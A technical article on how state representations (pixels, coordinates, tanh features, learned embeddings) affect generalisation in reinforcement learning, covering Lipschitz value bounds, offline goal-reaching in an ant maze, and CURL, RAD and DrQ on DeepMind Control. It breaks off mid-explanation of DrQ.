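# How State Representations Affect Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning: Smooth Embeddings and Raw Pixels

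## Background: how distance between states governs generalisation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent might be a program that plays a video game or a controller that moves a robot's joints. After each action, it receives a reward and faces a new situation. In all but the smallest problems, the agent never encounters most of the situations it could face, so it has to apply what it learned in one situation to others. How well this works depends on how the agent represents situations, because the representation determines which ones it treats as similar.

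### The agent and its inputs

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. The state is the set of facts about the environment that determine what happens next, such as the position and velocity of a cart on a track. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the present state and the action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now.

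The agent often receives an observation, such as a camera image, instead of the state itself. The image may leave out part of the state. For example, one photograph of the cart shows its position but not its speed. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual solution for Atari games, which is to give the agent the last few frames together so that motion becomes visible. An image also contains a lot that the agent does not need. An Atari frame has 33,600 pixels, but Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, point out that the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play Pong.

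An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the observation into a vector called the representation or embedding. The agent computes everything else from that vector. The policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The value function gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards from a state, and a variant called the Q-function gives the same sum for a state and a first action. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best possible policy could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

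Agents have to estimate these values from experience, and most do it by temporal-difference learning: they train the estimate at one state towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate at the next state. Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, start from a well-known version called Q-learning, whose update is

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × (reward + γ × best estimate at the next state),

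where η is a step size. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best estimate at the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.5. The target is then 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, and the estimate moves from 4 to 4.75. The target is itself partly a guess, so an error at one state leaks into the estimates at the states that lead to it.

If the agent keeps a table with one entry per state, this update changes one number. If a network computes values from a representation, the same update also shifts the values of other states with similar representations. This lets the agent generalise, but it does harm when states with similar representations should have different values.

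### Unseen states and unseen environments

In reinforcement learning, "generalisation" can mean two things. An agent that has explored part of a maze may act sensibly in a corridor of that maze it has not yet entered, or an agent trained on some mazes may act sensibly in a new one without further training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction and focuses on the second kind. Its recurring example is Procgen, a collection of games whose levels a program generates from a seed. Researchers train an agent on 200 fixed levels and then test it on the full distribution of levels. Older benchmarks such as Atari usually test an agent in the same environment it was trained in.

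The standard measure of generalisation to new environments is the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training situations and on unseen ones. An agent that scores 9 on its training levels and 6 on new levels has a gap of 3. An agent that acts at random scores equally badly everywhere and has a gap of zero, so Kirk and colleagues want the gap reported only alongside test performance. Within a single environment, the more natural measure is sample efficiency, the performance an agent reaches in a given number of environment steps.

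Distance between representations matters in both familiar and new environments. In a familiar environment, neighbouring states only need to have similar values. In a new environment, such as the same task with a different background, the encoder must also place unfamiliar observations close to familiar ones that call for the same behaviour, which the training data may not have required it to do.

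### Five states and three distances

Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, illustrate the role of distance with a five-state process. They measure the distance between the states in three ways and look at the neighbourhoods each produces. A state's neighbourhood is all the states within a given distance of it.

If a metric puts every state at distance 1 from all the others, an agent that knows the values of some states can infer nothing about the rest. If it instead puts every pair of states at distance 0, the agent can copy a value from any state to any other after a single sample, but the copied value will be wrong wherever the true values differ. A metric that groups states by their long-term dynamics lies between these extremes. Each neighbourhood contains several states with similar values, so what the agent learns about one is roughly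 correct for the others. A distance that depends on the rewards, transitions or actions that follow from a state is called a behavioural metric, and bisimulation metrics are the best-known family.

A useful distance keeps the value function smooth while making neighbourhoods as large as possible. Smoothness alone is not enough, because every bounded function is smooth under the isolating metric, where distinct states are never close together. The merging metric makes neighbourhoods as large as they can be, but only constant functions are smooth under it.

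Le Lan and colleagues checked the effect on 100 randomly generated processes, each with 200 states and 5 actions. They revealed the optimal values of a fraction of the states and gave each remaining state the value of its nearest revealed neighbour. Metrics that record only whether two states are exactly equivalent did poorly, because hardly any states in a random process are equivalent. Graded metrics did better. A variant of bisimulation that lets an action in one state match a different action in the other gave the smallest error for state values, but it failed to generalise at all when each action needed a separate value. Two states can have the same value and still require different actions, so a distance that works well for a value function may work badly for a Q-function. The processes were tiny, and Le Lan and colleagues computed the distances from a full description of each one,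 which a learning agent does not have.

### Lipschitz continuity and a bound on the value function

Smoothness here means Lipschitz continuity. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L times the distance between its inputs, so a smaller L means a smoother function. If a value function is L-Lipschitz and an agent estimates a state's value by copying the value of another state at distance δ, the error is at most Lδ. L can itself be bounded using properties of the environment.

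Take two states at distance δ, and assume for simplicity that transitions involve no chance. Suppose the reward function is L_R-Lipschitz, so that the same action earns rewards that differ by at most L_R·δ. Suppose also that one step with the same action takes the two states to successors at most L_P·δ apart. Now follow the same sequence of actions from both starting points. After t steps the two trajectories are at most L_P^t·δ apart, their rewards differ by at most L_R·L_P^t·δ, and discounting multiplies this by γ^t. The total difference is at most

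L_R·δ × (1 + γL_P + (γL_P)² + …) = δ × L_R/(1 − γL_P),

provided that γL_P is below 1. The best sequence of actions from one state is also available from the other, so neither optimal value can exceed the other by more than this amount. The optimal value function is therefore Lipschitz with constant L_R/(1 − γL_P). Gelada and colleagues prove the general version for random transitions, where L_P bounds the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, meaning the least average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

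With L_R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if nearby states stay the same distance apart (L_P = 1). It rises to 100 when L_P = 1.1. When L_P = 1.2, γL_P is 1.08, so the terms of the sum grow and there is no bound. Differences between trajectories then build up faster than discounting shrinks them. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) expresses the same condition in terms of chaotic systems, showing that the value function is Lipschitz when the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, is smaller than −log γ.

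The value function can be smooth even when no bound is available. If every state gives the same reward, for example, the value is constant however far the trajectories diverge. Gelada and colleagues also note that the condition is unnecessary when episodes end after finitely many steps, because the sum then has finitely many terms. With γL_P = 1.08, for instance, twenty steps give a constant of about 46.

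In *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, Harder and Peitz (2024) show that the value function keeps some regularity even in infinite-horizon problems. For a fixed policy and a Lipschitz reward, the values of two states a distance δ apart differ by at most a constant times δ^β, with β = ln(1/γ)/ln L_P when γL_P exceeds 1. This property, called Hölder continuity, is weaker than Lipschitz continuity. It holds because two trajectories in a bounded space can never be further apart than the width of the space. For γ = 0.9 and L_P = 1.2, β is about 0.58, so an agent needs a sample about 54 times closer to cut the guaranteed error tenfold. Under Lipschitz continuity, ten times closer would be enough. The value function can still be very jagged. Harder and Peitz cite the deterministic logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) with reward x, whose value function has no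 derivative at any point once γ is at least 0.5. Adding a little Gaussian noise to every step makes the value function differentiable.

For a policy other than the optimal one, the condition is stricter, because the policy may choose different actions in two nearby states. If the policy is L_π-Lipschitz, the condition becomes γL_P(1 + L_π) < 1. Le Lan and colleagues warn that when the action set is finite and the state space is connected, a deterministic policy can be continuous only if it takes the same action everywhere. Any other deterministic policy is discontinuous, and its value function may be too.

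All these constants depend on the distance used. Doubling every distance in a representation halves L_R, leaves L_P unchanged, and halves the bound on the value function's Lipschitz constant, but doesn't make the problem easier. To interpret a Lipschitz constant, we also need to know how spread out the states are and how many fall within a neighbourhood.

### A sliding dot in pixels and in coordinates

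In one example, a white dot, 4 pixels by 4, slides horizontally across a black image 84 pixels wide. The dot's position runs from 0 to 80, and the value of each state is that position divided by 80. In coordinates, the distance between two states is the difference between their positions. In pixels, it is the Euclidean distance between the images, with black as 0 and white as 1. When the dot shifts by d positions, up to 4, d columns of four pixels turn black and d others turn white, so 8d pixels change and the distance is √(8d). For larger shifts, the old and new dots don't overlap, so 32 pixels differ and the distance stays at √32.

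| Shift of the dot | Distance in coordinates | Distance in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.90 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.66 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.66 |
| 60 | 60 | 5.66 |

In pixel distance, a dot 5 pixels away is as far as one 60 pixels away. Suppose an agent knows the values at positions 8, 24, 40, 56 and 72 and predicts every other value from the nearest of these. In coordinates, no position is more than 8 from a sample, so the error is at most 8/80 = 0.1. In pixels, each sample overlaps with only seven positions, its own and three on either side, so the five samples cover 35 positions. The other 46 overlap no sample and are equally far from all five, as under the metric that isolates every state. The agent's best prediction there is the average of the five known values, 0.5. Its mean error over those 46 positions is 0.26, against 0.07 in coordinates, and at the ends of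 the row it is off by 0.5.

The Lipschitz constant does not reflect this failure. Relative to the widest distance between any two frames, the value function is equally steep in coordinates and in pixels, because it changes by 1 over the full width of the space in both. The difference is in how many positions lie close to each sample. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, a sample must lie within a tenth of the widest distance. In coordinates, that radius includes 17 positions, so five samples cover the row. In pixels, the radius is 0.57 but adjacent frames are 2.83 apart, so the guarantee requires a sample at all 81 positions. This overstates the number of samples needed, because pixel distance still ranks overlapping frames correctly. Twelve well-spaced samples would be enough for every frame to overlap with one of them, though this is still more than twice as many as coordinates need.

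Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk (2011), in *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds*, analyse the same effect for a black disk that moves over a white background. For images with sharp edges, pixel distance grows like the square root of the movement, and for the disk it becomes constant once the disk has shifted by more than its diameter. They conclude that methods built on nearest neighbours must fail on such images unless the samples are dense. They propose replacing pixel distance with a distance based on optical flow, the field of motion that carries one image into the other.

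### How many samples a space needs

The dot moves in one dimension. The number of samples needed grows quickly with more dimensions, as the usual covering argument shows. If every state must lie within ε of a sample, a line of length 1 needs about 1/ε samples, a unit square about (1/ε)², and a d-dimensional unit cube about (1/ε)^d. At ε = 0.1, that is 10 samples for the line, 100 for the square and a million for a six-dimensional cube. If the white dot could move anywhere in a square image, a grid of 25 samples would keep every position within 8 of a sample in each direction, while ensuring that the dot always shared pixels with a sampled dot would take 144.

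Shah and Xie use this count to bound the number of steps that learning takes. Their algorithm covers the state space with small balls, keeps one set of Q-values per ball, and updates it from every observation that falls inside. The radius must be proportional to the acceptable error and inversely proportional to the steepness of the Q-function, so a function twice as steep needs balls half the size, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. Under purely random exploration of a well-behaved process, the algorithm reaches error ε after about (1/ε)^(d+3) steps. One sweep that visits every ball takes about (1/ε)^d steps, and the remaining factor comes from repeating the sweep. Halving the error therefore multiplies the bound by 32 in two dimensions and by 8,192 in ten. Other algorithms can't avoid this growth in general, because for any algorithm there is some problem of this smoothness that requires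 about (1/ε)^(d+2) samples.

A cover only has to include states that occur, so the formula does not rule out learning from images, even though an image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 dimensions. In *Zooming for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, Touati, Taiga and Bellemare (2020) use the covering dimension, the smallest exponent d for which (1/ε)^d balls suffice at every ε. They note that it is far below the number of coordinates when states lie near a low-dimensional surface. The frames of the sliding dot, for example, form a single curve, however many black pixels surround the dot. Measuring distance in pixels still increases the number of balls needed. Pixel distance grows like the square root of the shift, so a ball of half the radius covers a quarter of the movement. With very fine pixels, the curve therefore needs about (1/ε)² balls, compared with 1/ε when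 distance is measured in the dot's coordinates.

There is evidence that the states of simulated robots also occupy few dimensions. In *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) prove that the states an agent reaches over a short time concentrate near a surface of at most 2d_a + 1 dimensions, where d_a is the number of action dimensions. Each action dimension contributes one direction by pushing the state and a second through its knock-on effects, and the system's drift adds one more. For a simulated cheetah with torques at six joints, the limit is 13. The proof assumes deterministic transitions and very wide two-layer networks. To test the limit, Tiwari and colleagues recorded the states that trained agents visited in four tasks of the MuJoCo physics simulator, and the estimated dimension was below the limit in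 every task. When they raised the number of state dimensions from 3 to 10 in a toy system with one action dimension, the estimate never exceeded 3, although a controller free to vary its commands over time could have reached every point of the space.

Those measurements were made on sensor readings. Rendering such a state as an image adds degrees of freedom only if something else in the picture, such as the background, varies independently of the state. An encoder that keeps this variation passes the extra dimensions on to the policy.

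### From nearest neighbours to networks

Results from agents that use nearest neighbours fit the argument. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell et al., 2016) introduced an agent that estimates values from the most similar situations in its memory. The paper compares random projections of the image, which roughly preserve pixel distance, with features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. On Atari, random projections usually did as well or better, because the agent often returned to exactly the same state, and a poor distance measure does little harm when that state is already in memory. In the three-dimensional mazes of Labyrinth, where the agent rarely saw a state twice, the learned features did better, and using more neighbours made a marked difference to the score.

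Most deep reinforcement learning, however, processes images with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and do not compare frames by raw pixel distance. The sliding dot therefore shows the problem an encoder has to fix, but does not predict how a network will perform. Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, tested a similar case, in which a network receives an image with one white pixel and must output that pixel's coordinates. The white pixels in two different images never overlap, so every image is equally far from every other in raw pixel distance, and nearest neighbours would be useless. Yet when they split the positions at random into training and test sets, a four-layer convolutional network with fully connected layers located pixels in unseen positions to within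 half a pixel on average. When they held out one whole quadrant of the image, the same architecture failed completely. A much smaller network, whose first layer received each pixel's coordinates as extra input, succeeded on both splits.

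## The ant maze: two encodings of the same coordinates

The networks of Liu and colleagues located pixels better once they received coordinates. But the same coordinates can be written as numbers in many ways, and the choice can change how well an agent generalises even when every version contains the same information. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot is trained by offline reinforcement learning, which means it learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and can't try anything out while it learns.

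### The experiment

The ant is a four-legged robot that must walk from any place in a large maze to any other. Its state consists of its x and y position and 27 readings of its own body, 29 numbers in all. Park and colleagues trained a policy by goal-conditioned imitation, in which a network receives the state and a goal and learns to copy the actions in the dataset. They left out the value function so that errors in its estimates couldn't affect the comparison.

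One policy received the state as it is. For the other, they replaced x with 32 features,

x̃_i = tanh((x − x_i)/δ), for i = 1, …, 32,

and did the same for y. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is steepest at 0. The centres x_i lie at even intervals from −2 to 38, and δ is the gap between neighbouring centres, 40/31 or about 1.29. For y, the centres run from −2 to 26. The 27 body readings stayed the same, so the new input has 91 numbers.

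Each feature rises smoothly from near −1 to near 1 as the robot passes its centre from left to right. At x = 10, the features centred well to the left are close to 1, those centred well to the right are close to −1, and only the few centred near 10 have values in between. The map from x to the features is continuous because tanh is. It is also invertible because tanh always increases, so any single feature is enough to recover x using x = x_i + δ·artanh(x̃_i), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The inverse is continuous too, so the two encodings differ only in how they arrange the positions.

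Park and colleagues then measured the squared difference between each policy's actions and those of an expert. The two policies had nearly identical errors on the training states and on held-out states from the same dataset. Their errors differed only on the states that each policy reached when it ran in the maze, where the tanh policy had a much lower error and performed much better.

The error in the maze is measured on the states that each policy reaches. A policy that makes an early mistake reaches less familiar states, where its error is likely to be even larger. Part of the gap may therefore come from small early differences that grew.

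### How the encoding changes distances

Away from the ends of the range, two values of x that are a·δ apart in the maze have features about 2√(a·coth a − 1) apart, where coth a is 1/tanh a. The distance between features is proportional to the movement in the maze for small movements and grows roughly like its square root for large ones.

| Movement along x | Distance in the raw coordinate | Distance in the 32 tanh features |
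|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 7.6 |

In the tanh features, a distance of 1 unit hardly shrinks, while a distance of 20 units shrinks by more than half. The two ends of the range are 40 units apart in the raw coordinate but about 11 apart in the features. A neighbourhood with a radius of a tenth of the widest distance therefore reaches 4 units to either side with the raw coordinate, but only about 1.3 units with the tanh features.

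The experiment shows that geometry matters, but not that smoother is better. The tanh features are more local, so by the covering argument they should make generalisation harder, because each sample has fewer close neighbours. The Lipschitz constant doesn't tell us whether smoother is better either. If we rescale both encodings to the same total width, every function of x is at least as smooth in the tanh features as in the raw coordinate, but the same is true of the sliding dot in pixels, where generalisation got worse.

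Park and colleagues do not test why the encoding helps. One plausible reason is locality. A network can subtract one feature from its neighbour to get a function that is far from zero only near one place, so it can learn to turn at one corner without changing its actions elsewhere. The scale of the inputs may also matter. Two raw states can differ by up to 40 in x but usually differ by much less in each body reading, so position dominates the distance between them. The tanh features bring faraway states with the same posture closer together, which may help leg movements learned in one corridor carry over to another. Dividing the raw coordinates by a constant would help separate the two explanations, because it shrinks all distances in the maze by the same factor without making the features more local.

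### Errors on states outside the data

The same pattern appears in standard offline algorithms. Park and colleagues took agents trained with implicit Q-learning, an offline method that avoids estimating the values of actions missing from the data. They continued training these agents through interaction on six tasks from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, and tracked the same three errors. In many tasks, only the error on the states the agent itself reached fell, while the training and validation errors often stayed flat. The error on the agent's own states also predicted performance best. Park and colleagues conclude that current offline methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can on the states in the data, and that behaviour on new states often limits performance.

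Two further experiments support this. When Park and colleagues collected data from expert policies with different amounts of added noise, performance generally improved with noisier data, because it covered more of the state space even though the actions were worse. They also corrected the policy while it ran, changing each action a it chose to a + β∇_a Q(s, a), a small step in the direction that most increases the learned Q-function. This improved performance on many of the eight tasks, so the Q-function evidently contained useful information about the states the policy encountered that the policy had not learned.

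The researchers acknowledge that squared error can penalise a good policy. If an agent can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, a policy that goes right will have a high error when the expert goes left. They also point out that no method can guarantee good actions on arbitrary new states without wider data or an assumption about the problem's structure. A choice of encoding is one such assumption. In the ant maze, the researchers had to supply it themselves, because the held-out data gave no reason to prefer the encoding they chose.

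### Later work on offline agents that reach goals

No one seems to have replicated the tanh comparison directly, but a cruder version of the encoding was already in use. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) trained agents on D4RL data for the same large maze, with x and y sorted into 32 bins each. If each bin has its own input that is either 0 or 1, any two different bins are equally far apart, so this encoding loses the order of the positions, unlike the tanh features.

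Neither version takes the walls into account. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may have almost the same x and y and still be a long walk apart. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the real difficulty is how the value function generalises in such cases. Its plots of learned values show errors for several algorithms, including ripples throughout the state space for one that learns by contrasting pairs of states. The paper concludes that generalisation has to follow temporal distance, the number of steps from one state to another. It attributes more of the problem to the value function than Park and colleagues do. Their imitation experiment shows that the problem remains even without a value function.

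Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, instead remove absolute position from the representation where the agent doesn't need it. Their agent has a high-level policy that uses the state and the goal to pick a short-term target, and a low-level policy that moves the legs. The high-level policy needs the robot's position in the maze, but the low-level policy can treat "walk to the corner straight ahead" as the same task in every corridor, so it can learn from all of them at once.

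They explain the benefit with a bound on the agent's error. The bound grows with the largest ratio of how often the best policy makes a move in a given situation to how often the dataset contains that move in that situation. Suppose the best policy spends 2% of its steps turning at each of four similar corners, while the dataset spends 1% of its steps turning at each of the first three and only 0.01% at the fourth. The ratio at the fourth corner is 200. If the agent treats all four corners as one situation, the ratio falls to 8/3.01, or about 2.7. The derivation assumes that there are finitely many states and that all states in a group need the same action.

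To find such groups, Wibault and colleagues train the representation of short-term targets together with the low-level policy, so that targets calling for similar actions get similar representations. An earlier method, HIQL, trained the representation with the value function instead. However, two targets can be equally far away in time and still require the robot to walk in opposite directions. Le Lan and colleagues found the same problem with distances based on state values. A second version of the algorithm also makes the low-level policy ignore where the whole scene is located. On high-dimensional tasks, the new agents outperformed both single-level policies and two-level ones tied to absolute position. Relative targets and the tanh features both helped, even though the targets remove differences between distant places and the features increase differences between nearby ones.

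### Features written by a language model

In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) set out to make the representation smoother, which was not a goal in the ant maze. They gave GPT-4 a description of a task and of each number in the state, and asked it for a Python function that computes additional features. In a simple maze, for example, the added feature was the distance from the agent to the target. The agent receives the new features along with the original state. GPT-4 also writes an extra reward based on these features.

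The method, called LESR, works in rounds. GPT-4 writes several candidate functions, and a separate agent trains briefly with each. For every feature, the program uses pairs of visited states to estimate the reward's Lipschitz constant with respect to that feature. GPT-4 receives these constants and the agents' scores, and writes new candidates that should have smaller constants. After the last round, a new agent trains with the best function, without further calls to GPT-4.

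In the Ant task, where the robot has to run forward, the Lipschitz constant of the reward was 560.2 with respect to the original state and 168.1 with respect to the new features alone. But this drop is weak evidence that smoothness caused the gains. Rescaling a feature is enough to lower its constant, and adding features to the state, even random numbers, can never raise the constant, because an extra coordinate can only increase the distance between two states. When Wang and colleagues gave agents only the new features, the agents did worse than with the combined state.

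The performance comparisons are more informative. The table gives average scores over five runs of a million steps each, with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, as the baseline. The last two rows are success rates.

| Task | TD3 | New features only | New reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,680 | 9,970 | 9,463 | 10,614 |
| Hopper | 3,194 | 3,325 | 3,159 | 3,425 |
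| Walker2d | 3,952 | 4,148 | 3,977 | 4,433 |
| Ant | 3,533 | 5,359 | 3,962 | 4,343 |
| Swimmer | 85 | 132 | 160 | 164 |
| Ant maze (open) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| FetchPush | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.91 |

The features clearly helped in Ant and in FetchPush, where a robot arm pushes an object to a target. In HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d they added 3 to 5 per cent, well within the variation between runs. In Swimmer, the new reward helped more than the features did. The features alone did not help in the ant mazes, probably because these agents had to explore from scratch. An agent that never reaches the goal has no reward to learn from, whatever its features. By contrast, the imitation agents of Park and colleagues learned from a dataset that already contained good routes.

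Wang and colleagues also report that LESR beat TD3 by an average of 91% after 300,000 steps, mostly because of large gains in Hopper and Swimmer. That step count appears to cover only the final run, not the steps that candidate agents used in the search.

### Atari games from 128 bytes of memory

In a compact state, the distance between two values can also be a poor guide to how similar the situations are. The Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of working memory, and *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard software for testing agents on Atari games, notes that this memory must hold a game's complete internal state. It is far smaller than a screen image and, unlike the image, includes everything that affects what happens next. But game programmers often packed several values into one byte. Suppose a byte holds two counters of four bits each. When the first goes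 from 1 to 2 and the second from 15 to 0, the byte changes only from 31 to 32, even though the two situations are quite different. Changing the first counter alone by 1 changes the byte by 16. Splitting the bytes into bits creates a different problem, because the neighbouring numbers 127 and 128 differ in all eight bits.

*Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (Sygnowski and Michalewski, 2016) compared networks trained on the console's 128 bytes of memory with a convolutional network that received the screen. All of them used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the Q-function. The larger memory network, with four hidden layers, reached best scores of 178 in Breakout, 2,680 in Seaquest and 66 in Bowling. The screen network reached 213, 1,808 and 54. An older agent that used a linear function of individual bits and pairs of bits had scored only 4, 594 and 29, though under a different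 evaluation method. This agent received the same information as the memory networks, but a linear function apparently could not make good use of it.

These scores do not establish whether memory or the screen is the better input. Each is the highest point on a noisy training curve, and when Sygnowski and Michalewski retested the best Breakout networks with new random seeds, every score was about 30% lower. Other settings mattered just as much. The smaller memory network's Seaquest score rose from 1,360 to 2,064 when it repeated each action for eight frames instead of four. Networks given both the memory and the screen did no better than those given the screen alone. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out, and the memory agents seemed to ignore the oxygen level, although it was always in their input.

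### A low-dimensional state in a wide layer

The tanh encoding turns 29 inputs into 91, but this need not make learning harder, because a smooth, invertible map does not change the dimension of the set of states that occur. Tiwari and colleagues derived a limit of 2d_a + 1 for this dimension, where d_a is the number of action dimensions. The ant has eight motors, so under either encoding the states it reaches over a short time lie near a surface of at most 17 dimensions.

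Tiwari and colleagues also tried to exploit this structure by making the network wider. They used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, with layers of 1,024 units, and replaced one ordinary layer in each network with a sparse one. This layer computes

ReLU(Z + αWᵀ(Z − WZ) − αλ),

where Z is the input to the layer, W holds the learned weights, α is a step size, λ sets the strength of the sparsity, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Subtracting αλ pushes many units to zero, so each state activates only some of them. Ideally, states on the same local surface share a few units, and states on different surfaces use different ones. A policy could then change its behaviour in one region without disturbing it in another, much as it might with the tanh features.

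Averaged over 16 runs, agents with this change earned more reward in Ant, in a walking task for another four-legged robot, and in two tasks with a simulated dog. The unmodified algorithm failed to learn either dog task. The sparse network has the same number of weights as the ordinary one, so network size does not explain the gain. The improvement may still have come from easier optimisation rather than a better match to the low-dimensional set of states, and final rewards alone cannot show which.

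## DeepMind Control: learning from images against learning from coordinates

The simulated robots in the previous experiments received their positions and joint readings as numbers. An agent with only a camera has to recover those quantities from pixels, which used to make learning far slower. Researchers often measure the difference on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as swinging up a pole, catching a ball in a cup and making a two-legged figure walk. The simulator provides both the coordinates and a rendered image, so the same algorithm can learn the same task from either. In 2020, several groups got agents to learn from images nearly as fast as from coordinates on some of these tasks. Shifting each image by a few pixels was the most effective change and one of the simplest.

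### The gap in 2020

The comparison uses soft actor-critic, which trains a critic and a policy. The critic estimates the Q-function by temporal-difference learning on past transitions stored in a replay buffer. The policy learns to choose actions with high estimated Q-values, with a bonus for staying partly random. An agent that learns from images receives the last three frames together and has a convolutional encoder that feeds both the critic and the policy.

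*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports average scores over ten runs for six tasks. The best possible score is about 1,000. Each cell gives the score after 100,000 simulator steps, then after 500,000. CURL and RAD are methods of learning from images.

| Task | Coordinates | Raw images | CURL | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 811 / 923 | 224 / 192 | 767 / 926 | 856 / 947 |
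| Cartpole, swing up | 835 / 848 | 200 / 419 | 582 / 845 | 828 / 863 |
| Reacher, easy | 746 / 923 | 136 / 145 | 538 / 929 | 826 / 955 |
| Cheetah, run | 616 / 795 | 130 / 197 | 299 / 518 | 447 / 728 |
| Walker, walk | 891 / 948 | 127 / 42 | 403 / 902 | 504 / 918 |
| Cup, catch | 746 / 974 | 97 / 312 | 769 / 959 | 840 / 974 |
| Mean | 774 / 902 | 152 / 218 | 560 / 847 | 717 / 898 |

After 100,000 steps, the agent trained on raw images scored a fifth of what it scored with coordinates. By 500,000 steps its score had hardly improved, and on two tasks it had fallen, so slower learning alone does not explain the gap. With RAD, a large gap remained at 100,000 steps only for the cheetah and the walker, which have to coordinate several joints to move, and the average gap had almost disappeared by 500,000 steps.

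### CURL: matching two crops of the same moment

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, added a second training task for the encoder, called contrastive learning. The encoder has to recognise that two different crops come from the same moment. Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent draws 512 stacks of three frames from the replay buffer. Each frame is 100 by 100 pixels.
2. It cuts two random crops of 84 by 84 pixels from each stack. Within a crop, all three frames use the same position, which preserves the motion between them.
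3. The encoder turns the first crop into a vector of 50 numbers, the query q. A slowly changing copy of the encoder turns the second crop into another vector, the key k.
4. The agent scores every query against every key using qᵀWk, where W is a learned matrix. The encoder and W then change so that each query scores highest with the key from its own stack.
5. The weights of the slow copy move 5% of the way towards those of the encoder.

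The loss for one query is

−log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σ_i exp(qᵀWk_i) ],

where k₊ is the matching key and the sum runs over all the keys in the batch. Suppose a batch has only four stacks, and a query scores 2 with its own key and 0 with the other three. The fraction is then e²/(e² + 3), or 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If the matching score rises to 4, the loss falls to 0.05. Soft actor-critic trains on the same batch, and the encoder learns from both the contrastive loss and the critic's error.

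This loss pulls together the embeddings of two views of the same moment and pushes apart those of every other pair in the batch, including frames in which the best action is the same. It ignores rewards and transitions, so it does not produce a behavioural metric.

Srinivas and colleagues compared CURL with the coordinate-based agent on 16 tasks, with ten runs on each of the six tasks above and three on each of the others. CURL learned about as quickly on most of them but fell behind on the harder ones. To find out why, they trained a separate network to predict the coordinates from three frames. Its error was low on the tasks where CURL kept up, higher for the cheetah and the walker, and highest for the humanoid and the swimmer, where no image-based method of the time made any progress. They suggest that the frames may lack some of the information in the coordinates. Prediction error and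 poor performance could also be correlated because bodies with more joints are harder both to see and to control.

Two further tests separate the parts of the method. In the first, only the contrastive loss, and not the critic, trained the convolutional layers. The agent still did nearly as well as possible on most tasks, but much worse on the cheetah. In the second, the contrastive loss used crops but soft actor-critic received the uncropped images. After 500,000 steps, this version scored about twice as much as the agent with raw images, while full CURL scored about four times as much. Much of the gain therefore came from giving crops to soft actor-critic, which can be done without a contrastive loss.

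### RAD and DrQ: altered images alone

RAD, the method of Laskin and colleagues, randomly alters each image before the agent trains on it and leaves the rest of soft actor-critic unchanged. This technique, called data augmentation, is standard in image recognition. RAD scored higher than CURL on all six tasks at both step counts, and it matched the coordinate-based agent on 11 of 15 tasks. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation alone gives better scores than CURL.

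Laskin and colleagues tried six image alterations on the walker, including rotating the image, turning it grey and covering a small patch. They tested these singly and in pairs. Most helped, but random cropping on its own worked best by a wide margin. A crop moves the picture and hides its edges, so they tested the two effects separately. Moving the full image within a larger blank frame gave the benefit, while hiding the edges did little. In some cases, a frame only two pixels larger in each direction was enough.

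*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) describes a closely related method called DrQ, which shifts images by up to 4 pixels and also averages over several shifted copies. The critic's target becomes

reward + γ × (1/K) × Σ_k Q(k-th shifted copy of the next image, next action),

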